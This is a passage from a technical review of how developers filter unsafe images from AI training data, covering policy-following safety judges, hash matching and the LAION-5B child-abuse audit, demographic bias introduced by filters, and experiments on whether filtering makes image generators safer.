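The rewritten rules forbid some innocent pictures. A synchronised swimmer doing the splits breaks the rule about legs. Another rule forbids bending at the waist with the buttocks level with the torso or higher, even in full clothing, which rules out many yoga photographs and a person weeding a garden. A parent asleep next to a baby breaks the rule against two people touching on a bed. But a suggestive pose with the knees together passes the rule about legs. The original rule on violent death applied to the bodies of people who appear to have died from guns, explosions or stab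 wounds. The new one requires visible injuries, so a covered body at a crime scene would probably pass. None of the 14 rules has an exception for medicine, news or art, so a photograph of surgery can break the one about internal organs.

Measurable rules do, however, make it easier for outsiders to check whether developers applied their own constitution, because two people who may never agree on whether a pose is suggestive can still measure an angle. A crude rule can also be good enough for filtering, as the crude blocklist in *Deep Ignorance* was when it kept the targeted knowledge out of the model. But the angle between two legs is a much weaker sign of sexual content than a technical term is of the knowledge it comes from. Researchers could test how much this matters by having people label ordinary photographs under the original vague rule and comparing those labels with the results under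 the new one. Wang and colleagues don't report such a test.

### From a balanced test to a corpus

The CLUE test set is half unsafe, whereas most image collections are overwhelmingly acceptable. Suppose a corpus has one million images and 1% of them are unsafe. If CLUE with InternVL2-76B keeps the same recall and false positive rate, then it flags:

- unsafe images: 10,000 × 0.959 = 9,590
- acceptable images: 990,000 × 0.063 = 62,370
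- precision: 9,590 / (9,590 + 62,370) ≈ 13%

So about seven of every eight images the developers remove would be acceptable, and 410 unsafe ones would stay. Losing 6.3% of the acceptable images may be tolerable in a large corpus, but most of those lost would be pictures that resemble violations, such as medical images, swimwear and news photographs from wars.

The same calculation gives a different result for the smaller models. If 1% of images were unsafe, Qwen2-VL-7B would have a precision of about 35% with the whole constitution in its prompt, compared with 5% with CLUE. Plain prompting would still be a poor filter, because it would miss nearly two thirds of the unsafe images, but CLUE's higher F1 on a balanced test doesn't show how low its precision would be when unsafe images are rare.

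The real false positive rate may be well below 6.3%, because the safe pictures in the test were meant to be difficult, and an ordinary landscape is unlikely to trigger a rule about fatal injuries. If the rate were 0.5%, precision would be about 66%. However, the test may have made violations too easy to detect. All the pictures came from a text-to-image model, and the team discarded those that matched their prompts poorly, so the remaining ones probably show violations more clearly than real photographs do. The team did not train a model on data filtered with CLUE, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing the flagged images would make a model safer.

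Computing time is another obstacle. With InternVL2-76B, CLUE takes about 102 seconds per image on four A100 processors, or almost 13 processor-years for a million images. Wang and colleagues suggest using CLUE to label examples for training a smaller judge. This would resemble the method that worked best for Anthropic on text, except that the labels would come from a model applying rules.

### LlavaGuard

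In *LlavaGuard*, Helff, Friedrich and colleagues (2024) trained a judge on pictures that people had labelled, and kept a written policy in its prompt. The policy has nine categories, including hate, nudity, weapons and drugs, self-harm and disasters. Each category lists what a picture should not contain and what it can contain. The weapons and drugs category, for example, allows pictures of weapons in a legal and safe setting but says pictures should not promote alcohol. Developers can move an item from one list to the other, or permit a whole category, for instance if cannabis is legal where they work.

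The team began with the Socio-Moral Image Database, which psychologists had assembled for studying moral judgement, and added pictures from web searches until every category had at least 100. The full dataset has 5,466 examples. To teach the model to follow a changed policy, they relabelled some unsafe pictures as safe and changed the policy to permit the category each one violated. In other examples they permitted up to three unrelated categories and kept the unsafe label, so that the model would not learn to call every picture safe whenever the policy contained an exemption. They also trained the model to explain its verdicts, using example explanations written by another model. For pictures judged under the standard policy, that other model received the correct verdict before writing its explanation.

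On a test set of 824 examples, the 7-billion-parameter version reached a balanced accuracy of 90.8% (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe pictures) and caught 91.4% of the unsafe pictures. A version with half a billion parameters reached a balanced accuracy of 88.7%. GPT-4o reached 72.9% and caught 56% of the unsafe pictures.

LlavaGuard does much worse in Wang and colleagues' comparison, where an earlier version with 34 billion parameters caught only 26% of the pictures that broke CLUE's rules. CLUE caught 94% with a base model of the same size. Older image classifiers also did poorly, with F1 scores of at most 0.515. But these judges had learned other rules. LlavaGuard's policy explicitly allows affectionate couples, for example, so passing a picture of two people kissing is correct under that policy. Wang and colleagues acknowledge testing the rival judges as they were, and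 present the results as evidence that such judges don't generalise to new rules. When they modified LlavaGuard's prompt, its recall fell slightly, to 24%.

Helff and colleagues ran their judge, LlavaGuard, on ImageNet, a collection of 1.3 million pictures that researchers have long used to train image classifiers. It flagged about 20,000 of them, or 1.5%. Even if all those flags were wrong, its false positive rate would be only about 1.5%, compared with about 10% on the test set, by the same calculation as for CLUE. A precision of 13% for CLUE is therefore probably too pessimistic for a corpus of everyday photographs.

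It is less clear how many of the 20,000 images broke the policy. The untrained base model flagged a similar number, about 23,000, but these included only 22% of the images LlavaGuard flagged, so the two models would remove mostly different images. Three colleagues of the team each reviewed 105 verdicts on pictures from several datasets and agreed with the safety rating in 88% of cases. If most of those pictures were harmless, the agreement rate is weak evidence that the flags were correct.

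LlavaGuard also needs far less compute than CLUE. Its smallest version takes 0.075 seconds per picture on one A100, or about 21 hours for a million pictures. Researchers have since used LlavaGuard to label a training corpus.

### Does the judge follow a changed policy?

Helff and colleagues measured how well a judge adapts to a changed policy by the share of policy exceptions it gets right. These are pictures that are unsafe under the standard policy but allowed under the changed one. The larger LlavaGuard got about 89% right, while ImageGuard, a rival judge, got about 17%. Both figures are calculated from a score that combines this share with accuracy, because the paper doesn't report the share separately. ImageGuard's accuracy barely changed whether the prompt contained its own policy or LlavaGuard's.

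A judge can score well on this measure by calling everything safe, because "safe" is the right answer for every exception. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a judge made by Meta, got all the exceptions right because it called almost every picture safe, with a recall below 1%. The measure can show that a judge allows more when the policy is loosened, but it doesn't test whether the judge allows less when the policy is tightened.

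In a test from March 2026, Piao, Yan and colleagues used an image editor to remove the offending detail from unsafe pictures, for example by turning a weapon into a camera (*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail*). People then labelled 62 pairs of original and edited pictures under five policies, ranging from one that permits everything to one that forbids even a kiss.

QwenGuard-7B, trained on the same data as LlavaGuard, scored 84.6 on LlavaGuard's own test, compared with 57.1 for a Qwen model without safety training. Averaged over the five new policies, QwenGuard's score fell to 32.8, below both LlavaGuard's 44.2 and the 48.7 of the Qwen model without safety training. Training on labels made QwenGuard better at applying one policy and worse at applying others. When the policy explicitly allowed guns in museum exhibits, QwenGuard still flagged a revolver in a display. It also lost some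 ability to follow ordinary instructions, and answered a question about the number of oncoming cars with a safety report.

Piao and colleagues trained a judge by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for verdicts that agreed with the policy in its prompt. It scored 49.4, hardly better than the untrained model's 48.7 given how small the test was. The policies at the extremes are deliberately odd, and few developers would permit everything, but a filter has to follow the constitution it gets, including the parts its training data didn't prepare it for.

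*PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a larger test, with 2,000 questions about 265 pictures under 28 policies. The policies come from realistic settings such as medical education, journalism and family products. The main measure, the Policy Shift Score, uses pairs of questions about the same picture, where one policy allows it and the other blocks it. A judge gets credit only if it answers both correctly. A judge that gives a picture the same verdict under every policy scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores about 25.

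| Judge | F1 (%) | Policy Shift Score |
|---|---|---|
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 39.2 | 9.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard-7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

F1 can be misleading here. About half the questions have "block" as the right answer, so a judge that blocked everything would have 50% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of about 67. The F1 of 59 for GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised safety judge, is therefore no evidence of skill, and its Policy Shift Score of 3.2 suggests that it almost always ignored the policy. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also scored below random guessing. GPT-5.4 and Gemini did much better, but they still failed to get both versions right about half the time. Judges generally did better on nudity and violence than on privacy, brands, regulated goods or text inside a picture,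 where the exceptions are subtler.

The judge that Song and colleagues trained themselves scored best. They trained it on matched pairs, in which the same picture appears once with a policy that blocks it and once with a policy that allows it. Training penalized the judge unless its score for "unsafe" was higher under the blocking policy by at least a set margin. Without this penalty, the average F1 fell from 76.9 to 59.2, so the gain does not come simply from more data. Training on written-out reasoning gave worse results than training on the verdict alone. On policies not used in its training, the judge had a lower F1 than Gemini (67.0 against 74.2) but still had the higher Policy Shift Score. People who answered the same questions were 88–90% accurate.

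Both studies are about judges that screen pictures in a product, where the policy may differ between customers. A team filtering a corpus typically has one constitution and could train a judge for that constitution alone, as Anthropic did with its small classifier. The ability to follow a changed policy then matters mainly when the team revises its rules or wants to check whether the judge is applying them or the ones it learned earlier.

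*SafeAtlas-VL* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the free written policy with a fixed list of 15 kinds of harm and five levels of severity. Its judge also outputs a continuous risk score, which suits filtering because developers can move the threshold, but they can't redefine what counts as harm without retraining. To label the training images, the team had two OpenAI models rate each one and discarded those on which the models disagreed. This probably removed many of the borderline images for which a filter most needs guidance.

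### Storing facts or examples instead of verdicts

To check pictures against their 28 policies, Song and colleagues had three vision-language models answer about 53 factual questions per picture, such as whether it shows exposed genitals, a real weapon or a medical setting. A short program then applied each policy to the majority answers, so no one had to decide directly whether a picture broke a policy. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers, though they may share mistakes.

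The questions resemble CLUE's preconditions, but the policies can contain exemptions for medicine, art and news, which CLUE's rules lack. The method looks promising for curating a corpus. Developers could have models answer the questions once for every image and store the answers. If they later revised the constitution, they would only have to rerun the program. They could also see which fact caused each removal. However, the rules could use only facts covered by the questions. Song and colleagues used the method to label their benchmark and training data, but did not try it as a filter.

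*Case as Judge* (2026) describes a system called CaseLaw that stores past decisions. Its operators change the policy by updating the library of cases, without changing the models or the prompt. Examples can convey a boundary that is hard to put into words, but readers have to infer from them what the policy forbids.

*Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) compared written instructions with past examples on real posts from Bluesky, a social network. The best results from each approach were about equal. This is some evidence that written rules are not inherently a worse guide than examples, at least for current vision-language models. On randomly chosen posts, models reached an F1 of 0.60, well above the 0.22 of Bluesky's moderation system at the time but well below the 0.949 that CLUE reached on its balanced set of generated pictures. The two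 tests differ in many ways, and one likely reason for the gap is that violations are rare among random posts.

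## What do image filters miss, and what do they wrongly remove?

Researchers could count the mistakes of CLUE and LlavaGuard because their test images had labels. Nobody has labelled a collection of billions of images, so a filter's mistakes there are found only if someone audits the data afterwards. The best-known case is LAION-5B, which the German non-profit LAION released in 2022. It consists of links to 5.8 billion images on the public web, with captions and some scores, so anyone training a model on it must download the images. Developers trained Stable Diffusion, a popular text-to-image model, on parts of it.

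Thiel (2023) reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that LAION-5B included many hundreds of known child sexual abuse material (CSAM) images, as well as new ones that outside organisations then verified. LAION withdrew the dataset in December 2023 and released a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024.

### Why LAION's own filter failed

In response to the report, LAION pointed out that it had filtered the data for illegal content before release. Thiel described that filter in an interview, *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023). A model compared each picture with a list of keywords for unwanted content. Some of the keywords were legal terms about age, which a model can hardly match to anything visible in a picture.

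LAION also had a classifier that scored each picture for how likely it was to be unsafe. Most of the abuse images Thiel found scored above 90%, but LAION published the scores next to the links instead of removing the links. Thiel told Hendrix that the first models trained on the dataset used a broad cross-section of it, including pictures with high scores. Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said it had filtered the LAION data before training, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data* (2023).

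### Why illegal images need a separate procedure

To build a judge for violence or nudity, developers collect examples, label them and measure recall on a test set. They generally can't do this for child abuse images because the law forbids them to hold or even search for such images. They also can't generate test examples, as Chen and colleagues did for weapons text, because in many countries the generated images would be illegal too. *Metadata-Based Detection of Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2020) notes that researchers had therefore tested their detectors on unrealistic images or on small sets that the authorities checked for them. *Putting the Count Back Into Accountability* (2024) describes combining classifiers that developers can train legally, starting with one for sexual activity and one for age. But developers still can't measure how many abuse images the combined classifiers miss.

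Even the training data for a nudity detector can contain illegal images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection's *Child sexual abuse and exploitation images identified in dataset* reports that NudeNet, a collection of more than 700,000 images for training such detectors, contained nearly 680 images known or suspected to be abusive or otherwise harmful pictures of minors. More than 250 academic works had cited or used NudeNet or a classifier trained on it.

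Developers can avoid handling the images by using hash matching. Child protection organisations hold known abuse images legally and compute a short fingerprint, or hash, of each one. They share only the hashes, which developers compare with those of their own files. There are two kinds of hash:

- A cryptographic hash, such as MD5 or SHA-1, identifies an exact copy. If someone resizes the picture or changes a single pixel, the hash no longer matches.
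- A perceptual hash changes little when the picture changes little, so it can also find altered copies.

Microsoft's PhotoDNA is the most widely used perceptual hash for abuse images. According to *Do You See What I See?* (2022), it converts a picture to greyscale, shrinks it to 400 by 400 pixels, divides it into parts and takes measurements from each part. Two pictures match if their measurements are close enough. Microsoft keeps the details secret to make evasion harder, which also prevents independent audits.

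*MONET* (Aubin, Quintana and colleagues, 2026) describes a simpler perceptual hash used to find duplicates in a training set. It shrinks the picture to 32 by 32 grey pixels, converts these into frequencies and keeps the 64 lowest, which describe the coarse layout. Each frequency becomes a 1 if its value is above the median and a 0 if below. The distance between two pictures is the number of bits that differ between their hashes. Saving a picture with stronger compression changes few bits, but cropping or mirroring it can change as many as replacing it with an unrelated picture. The hash can also wrongly match different pictures. In MONET, a pill icon, a shoe and a memory card, each centred on a white background, had hashes only one bit apart.

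Neither kind of hash can find a new abuse image, because no organisation has a hash of it yet. Thiel therefore combined several methods, which he explained to Hendrix:

1. His team selected the entries most likely to show abuse, judging by their captions and LAION's scores, and submitted the links to PhotoDNA. Microsoft's service fetched each picture and compared it with known abuse images.
2. The Canadian Centre, which may legally view such material, checked the matches and discarded the false ones.
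3. The team searched for images whose numerical representations in the dataset were close to those of the confirmed matches. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which the team also submitted to PhotoDNA.
4. A classifier from Thorn, a child safety organisation, scored images that PhotoDNA had not matched. The Canadian Centre checked those with the highest scores.
5. The team compared the exact hashes in LAION's metadata with a list from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

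The researchers never viewed the images. According to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*, some came from mainstream social media, so a blocklist of disreputable websites would not have been enough. About 30% of the links the team checked no longer worked, but the pictures may have been online when developers downloaded their training data. Thiel guessed that the true number was two to five times what he had found.

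### What Re-LAION changed

LAION (2024) cleaned the dataset with exact hashes, which it had computed for every picture in early 2023 to detect whether anyone had swapped the picture behind a link. It compared these with 14 million hashes from the Canadian Centre, 2.2 million from the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain and 3,114 from Thiel. It removed the 2,236 matching links without opening any of them. They include the 1,008 links that Thiel's report had counted as confirmed or likely abuse images.

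LAION calls 2,236 an upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead, and argues that it refutes much higher estimates. But it is an upper bound only for exact copies of images on the lists, and LAION's own figures suggest that this leaves out a lot. The Canadian Centre's list produced 1,129 matches, the Internet Watch Foundation's 18 and Thiel's 1,714. These add up to more than 2,236 because the lists overlap. The two charities' lists account for at most 1,147 of the links, so LAION matched at least 1,089 only through Thiel's list. The charities' 16 million hashes of known images would therefore have missed nearly half of the links that LAION eventually removed. Some of Thiel's extra matches may have been false alarms, which LAION could not check without opening the links.

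LAION also removed far more than the matches from two versions of the dataset. For the "research" version, it removed about 65 million pairs in which the picture had an unsafe score above 0.95 and the text contained suspicious keywords. For the "research-safe" version, it removed every pair whose picture scored above 0.45, or about 176 million pairs. LAION chose 0.95 because it was the lowest score among the matches, although 92 samples from Thiel scored below that, according to its log.

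Of the 65 million pairs removed to make Re-LAION, at most one in 29,000 was a link that LAION had matched to suspected abuse. The other removals serve to hide these 2,236 links. Thiel had told Hendrix that he saw no safe way to clean the dataset, since anyone could compare the old and new versions to get a list of links to abuse images. Research groups with an old copy can now delete everything missing from Re-LAION without finding out which links were illegal.

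Removing a link from LAION's dataset leaves it in every other collection that took it from the same web archive, Common Crawl. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) points out that CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image-text pairs, overlaps substantially with LAION-5B because both come from that archive. LAION concluded that current filters are not reliable enough on their own, and recommended that anyone building a dataset from the web get hash lists from child protection organisations.

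### MONET and the "any detector" rule

MONET is a training set for text-to-image models from the company Jasper, and its pipeline applies several of these lessons. Aubin and colleagues started with 2.9 billion pairs from several open datasets, mainly LAION's. They dropped small or unattractive pictures and duplicates and added some generated images, which left 121.1 million. The safety filter then had three steps:

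- They kept images from LAION only if these were also in the research-safe version of Re-LAION. This removed 1.29 million.
- They ran three detectors for sexual and other "not safe for work" content, two of them public and one their own, and removed every image that any of the three flagged. This removed another 1.19 million.
- They took a small set of unsafe images, found the 100 most similar images still in the data and inspected them by hand. They found nothing harmful.

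This left 118.6 million images, and later steps, such as removing near-duplicates and watermarked pictures, reduced the final dataset to 103.8 million.

The "any detector" rule reduces misses because an unsafe image stays in the data only if all the detectors miss it. But wrong flags add up across detectors, as they do across the parts of a long item. Suppose three detectors each have a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and their mistakes are independent. The share of unsafe images that all three miss is 0.1³ = 0.1%, and the share of acceptable images that at least one flags is 1 − 0.995³ ≈ 1.5%. Requiring two detectors to agree gives a very different result:

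| Rule | Missed, per 10,000 unsafe images | Lost, per 100 million acceptable images |
|---|---|---|
| One detector alone | 1,000 | 500,000 |
| Any of three | 10 | about 1,490,000 |
| At least two of three | 280 | about 7,500 |

Real detectors tend to make the same mistakes, so the "any detector" rule would catch fewer images than the table suggests. In the worst case, all three miss the same images, and recall is no higher than with one detector. But the combined false positive rate is always at least as high as the worst detector's, so adding a detector that wrongly flags many images means wrongly removing all of them.

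Aubin and colleagues accept some false positives to minimise misses, and their appendix describes what was lost. Near its threshold, the public detector Bumble mainly flagged mildly unsafe or even safe images, typically nude sculptures and paintings. Many of the images rejected by Falcon, the other public detector, were not clearly unsafe. Losing art is a drawback for a model that should be able to paint, but they don't report how many of the 1.19 million images were acceptable.

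The hand inspection is only weak evidence about how many harmful images the filters missed. If the 100 images had been a random sample, finding no harmful ones would only show that the rate was probably below 3%, which still allows for about 3.5 million harmful images. The inspected images were instead chosen by similarity to a starting set, which is a harder test, but only for the kinds of content in that set. The restriction to Re-LAION doesn't cover the whole final dataset either, because 18.5 million of its images came from COYO, another dataset drawn from Common Crawl. Re-LAION's hash check covers these only where the two collections overlap.

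### Whose pictures does a similarity filter exclude?

The usual CLIP filter discards images that don't match their captions. It filters for quality rather than safety, but it removes far more data than the safety filters in MONET and can change who appears in the remaining data. In *Who's in and who's out?*, Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024) audited such a filter on a sample of 12.8 million image-caption pairs from CommonPool, part of the DataComp benchmark. Like the benchmark's creators, they kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP similarity.

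CommonPool doesn't record who is in a picture, so Hong and colleagues had to estimate it with a commercial face analysis tool, which found exactly one face in about 11,000 of 100,000 pictures. By the tool's labels, there were 42.1% more pictures of men than of women before filtering and 63.9% more after, so women's share fell from about 41% to 38%. The researchers call this exclusion amplification, because the filter removed a larger share of pictures from the group that already had fewer.

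Whether the filter kept a larger share of male or female faces depended on age. For faces the tool estimated to be 40 to 69 years old, the filter kept 20–24% of the women's pictures and 28% of the men's. For those it estimated to be under 20, the filter kept 24–28% of the girls' pictures and 23% of the boys'.

Captions showed a similar pattern. The share of pairs that passed ranged from about 70% for some identity words to about 30% for others, with "gay", "lesbian", "transgender", "homosexual", "Christian" and "Latinx" among the lowest. The average for the whole dataset was also 30%, but because these words are English, the better comparison is the 48% pass rate for pairs with English captions. The rate for other common languages was between 0% and 35%, as expected, since CLIP learned from English captions.

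Hong and colleagues also conclude that the filter favours Western countries. Most of the internet country codes with low pass rates belong to non-Western countries, but the gap between Western and non-Western countries was smaller when they looked only at English text. When they sorted websites by server location, India had the highest pass rate, at 43%, and Japan the lowest, at 10%. The apparent bias towards Western countries may therefore partly be a bias towards English.

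The audit does not show that CLIP scores a picture lower because of the person in it. Some groups may appear more often on websites with careless captions, and a fair filter would also remove those pictures. The face tool also makes mistakes, possibly more for some groups than for others. Whatever the reason, the pictures are still missing from the training data. Hong and colleagues did not train a model on that data, so they did not measure how the loss affects one.

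The team also found 211 sexually explicit captions among 400,000 pairs that DataComp's creators had already filtered for explicit text. That rate suggests between 6.3 and 7.2 million such captions in the full 12.8 billion pairs. The true number is probably higher, because the team read only English captions from websites that an internet company had already labelled as unsafe. The CLIP filter removed all but 11 of the 211, although it wasn't designed to remove explicit text.

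### DALL·E 2 and the missing women

OpenAI found a similar imbalance in 2022 in the safety filters for the training data of DALL·E 2, a text-to-image model. It had trained classifiers to remove violent and sexual images. For each category, the developers wrote a specification, collected a few hundred images that fitted it and a few hundred that didn't, and then asked people to label the images that the classifiers were likely to get wrong. They set the thresholds to favour recall over precision, because teaching a model something later is much easier than making it forget. The filters removed about 5% of the data, and most of the removed images broke no rule.

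To test the filters, OpenAI trained one version of an earlier model, GLIDE, on the filtered data and another on the unfiltered data. The filtered model generally produced less explicit content, but when OpenAI asked it for "a ceo", almost all the pictures showed men. The unfiltered model also favoured men, though less strongly. The filters had reduced the frequency of the word "woman" in the captions by 14%, and that of "man" by only 6%. To explain this, OpenAI suggested that the original data may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often, and that the classifiers may have been biased.

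OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining images more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs from a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, so two thirds of the remaining images are cats. Counting each dog image twice restores the balance.

With real images, nobody can list in advance every category that the filter has affected. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether an image x came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, with equal numbers from each, and set the weight to

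w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gives an 80% probability that an image came from the unfiltered data, the image's weight is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. In the cat and dog example, a dog image gets a weight of (1/2) / (1/3) = 1.5 and a cat image gets (1/2) / (2/3) = 0.75, so a dog image counts twice as much as a cat image.

The classifier must be imperfect, because a perfect one would give every remaining image the same weight and so change nothing. The filtered dataset is the unfiltered one with some images missing, so if the filter keeps a share k of the data, each remaining image is 1/k times as common in the filtered dataset as in the unfiltered one, and a perfect classifier would give it a weight of k. OpenAI deliberately used a simple classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but not identify exactly which images the filter had removed.

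With the weights, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were within 1% of their values in the unfiltered data. After OpenAI trained a filtered model further with the weights, the model also behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the examples where OpenAI had found bias. But the method only aims to restore the original proportions, including any bias they contain. It also can't restore what the filter removed completely. If every picture of women at a beach is gone, the weights can only increase the influence of other pictures of women.

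### Do text filters have the same problem?

Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026) compared seven text filters on web pages from Common Crawl in *What Are They Filtering Out?*. They looked up each named person's gender and origin in a database and counted how many mentions each filter removed. They classed people from formerly colonised countries and minorities such as African Americans as "post-colonial".

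| Filter | Western men | Western women | Post-colonial men | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 4.2% | 1.6% | 3.0% |
| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.5% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| Perspective (toxicity) | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| FastText (hate speech) | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% |
| profanity-check | 0.21% | 0.89% | 0.22% | 0.52% |
| Quality, compared with Wikipedia | 15.1% | 12.7% | 17.2% | 11.2% |
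| Quality, compared with pages linked from Reddit | 44.6% | 33.1% | 42.6% | 33.4% |

The first five filters are meant to reduce harm. All of them removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men, except Perspective, where the differences were tiny. This matches what OpenAI found for images, and the reason may be the same. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, though it was not among the most common for Western women in the full data. If sexual content features women more often, even a filter that makes no mistakes will remove more mentions of women. Reweighting might solve that part of the problem, but making the filter more accurate would not.

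But the effect on the whole corpus is small. Women account for 21.5% of all mentions before filtering and about 21.2% after the Shutterstock list, the harm filter that removed the most. The two quality filters remove much more, and they remove men at a higher rate than women. The stricter one raises women's share to about 25%, whereas the CLIP filter lowered women's share of the faces in CommonPool. So harm filters seem to affect women more in both text and images, but quality filters don't consistently favor either women or men. The comparison is rough because the text study counts only people well known enough to be in a database.

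The text study also shows how much the "any detector" rule can depend on the choice of detectors. FastText flagged 2,649 sentences and profanity-check flagged 2,155, but profanity-check caught only 36% of the sentences that FastText flagged. Removing every sentence flagged by either one would remove about 3,860, nearly 50% more than FastText alone. Filtering for quality was not a substitute for filtering for harm. The stricter quality filter removed 45% of all sentences but only about 31% of those that the harm filters had flagged, so flagged sentences made up a larger share of what was left.

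Some failures are specific to images. Image developers may not be allowed to inspect what a filter missed, which text developers can usually do. A CLIP filter can also discard a good picture because its caption is poor or not in English, a mistake that a text-only filter can't make. However, captions gave OpenAI an easy way to check a filter that had used only the pictures. Text developers have no such second source, but they could count identity words before and after filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on language models and found few attempts to limit how much filtering removes vulnerable groups from the data. Recent reports also tend to give less detail about their filters than earlier ones.

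## Does removing unsafe images make an image generator safer?

Auditing a filter for mistakes doesn't show whether it made a model safer. OpenAI's small test with GLIDE in 2022 suggested that filtering can help. For image generators in public use, most of the evidence comes from comparing releases. In *Image-Perfect Imperfections*, Wu, Shen and colleagues (2024) gave 1,334 risky prompts to three versions of Stable Diffusion. On average, 20.9% of the pictures from version 1.5 were unsafe, compared with 14.4% from version 2.1 and 11.3% from the later XL. Stability AI had removed some adult images from the training data for 2.1 but not for 1.5, which suggests that filtering helped. But the company also changed other parts of the model between releases, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

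In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled experiment that changed only the training data and was much larger and more detailed than the GLIDE comparison. They also tested 17 open-weight generators released between October 2022 and early 2026, and found that the share of unsafe pictures rose by about six percentage points a year, the opposite of the trend across the three versions of Stable Diffusion. Developers rarely publish their training data, so comparing released generators can't show how much the data contributed.

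### One generator, seven corpora

The team trained PRX, a text-to-image model with 1.2 billion parameters. PRX turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, guided by the prompt. A separate model, the text encoder, first converts the prompt into lists of numbers that PRX can use. The team used an encoder called T5-Gemma and kept its weights frozen while PRX trained, so removing pictures from the corpus could not change the encoder.

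The corpus had 7.94 million captioned pictures, all made by other image generators. LlavaGuard, which several of the same researchers had built, flagged 96,000 of them as unsafe, or 1.2%. The team then assembled seven versions of the corpus and trained one model on each:

| Corpus | Images | Unsafe images | Share unsafe | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered | 7.85 million | 0 | 0% | 16.6% |
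| Original | 7.94 million | 96,000 | 1.2% | 20.6% |
| Original with extra unsafe copies | 8.24 million | 412,000 | 5% | 25.5% |
| Original with more unsafe copies | 8.64 million | 829,000 | 9.6% | 26.4% |
| Random subset | 1 million | 12,100 | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| Small random subset | 100,000 | 1,200 | 1.2% | 23.5% |
| Subset with all the unsafe images | 1 million | 96,000 | 9.6% | 26.2% |

The last column comes from a test with 10,000 prompts and one picture per prompt. Of these prompts, 1,000 are safe and 9,000 are adversarial, meaning they are meant to elicit an unsafe picture. The adversarial prompts are split evenly across LlavaGuard's nine categories of harm. Many of the prompts come from websites such as Civitai, so they partly reflect what people really ask for.

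LlavaGuard both filtered the training data and graded the generated images, which could exaggerate the benefit. The team therefore graded the same images with three other safety classifiers. Their rates differed a lot, but filtering the original corpus lowered the unsafe share on all three, from 22.9% to 19.3% with ShieldGemma, from 12.0% to 9.2% with Stable Diffusion's safety checker, and from 11.0% to 9.2% with Llama Guard.

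### How large is the benefit?

The more unsafe images there were in the corpus, the more unsafe pictures the model produced, but the increase levelled off. Going from 0% to 1.2% added about four points, whereas going from 5% to 9.6% added less than one. Friedrich and colleagues summarise this with a curve that toxicologists use for the effect of a dose. If p is the percentage of unsafe training images, the percentage of unsafe outputs is

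q(p) = 16.6 + 10.6 × p^1.16 / (1.2^1.16 + p^1.16)

The fraction is 0 when p is 0, one half when p is 1.2, and close to 1 when p is large. So the curve starts at 16.6%, is halfway through its rise when p is 1.2%, and never exceeds about 27%. It has four adjustable numbers and the seven corpora have only four different values of p, so the close fit isn't strong evidence for this exact shape.

The curve can still help estimate what an imperfect filter would do. Suppose a filter with 90% recall cleans the corpus in which 9.6% of the images are unsafe. About 1% of the remaining images would be unsafe, and the curve predicts 21.5% unsafe outputs. Removing every unsafe image would lower the rate from about 26% to 16.6%, so the filter would remove nine tenths of the unsafe images but achieve only about half of the possible improvement. If the curve's shape is right, removing the last unsafe images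 makes the most difference, so recall matters more than the share of images removed would suggest.

Filtering reduced unsafe output only with adversarial prompts. With safe prompts, between 0.5% and 1.5% of the pictures were unsafe for every corpus, and the differences could be due to chance. With adversarial prompts, the rate was 18.3% after filtering and 22.8% without it. The team says that curation removes about 35% of the adversarial risk, but this compares the filtered corpus with a corpus with 5% unsafe images, which the team created by adding copies of unsafe images. Compared with the original corpus, filtering removed about a fifth of the risk.

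Training involves random choices, so the team trained the model five times on the original corpus and five times on the filtered one. Each model generated five sets of 10,000 pictures. The average unsafe rate was 21.8% for the original corpus and 17.7% for the filtered one, again a difference of about four points. In the results table, the first row and column are identical for both corpora, which looks like a copying mistake. The conclusion doesn't depend on them, since in the rest of the table, too, every rate for the filtered corpus is below every rate for the original.

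However, the rates for the filtered corpus ranged from 11.4% to 20.1%, a far wider spread than the sampling error of about 0.4 points would explain. If a team trains just one model on each of two filtered corpora and the models' rates differ by only two or three points, the difference may be due to chance.

Filtering didn't clearly reduce image quality in *No Safe Dose*, as measured by standard scores for how closely the generated pictures resemble real ones, how well they match their prompts and how much people would probably like them. That isn't very surprising, because the filter removed only 1.2% of the corpus and such scores can miss changes in particular subjects. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested a much more drastic step, removing pictures of children from training data. The overall quality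 score mostly stayed the same, but the women in pictures of a "mother" looked older, and one model had more trouble drawing a playground. The scores in *No Safe Dose* also wouldn't reveal a shift like the one OpenAI found when its filtered model drew fewer women.

### The share of unsafe images or their number?

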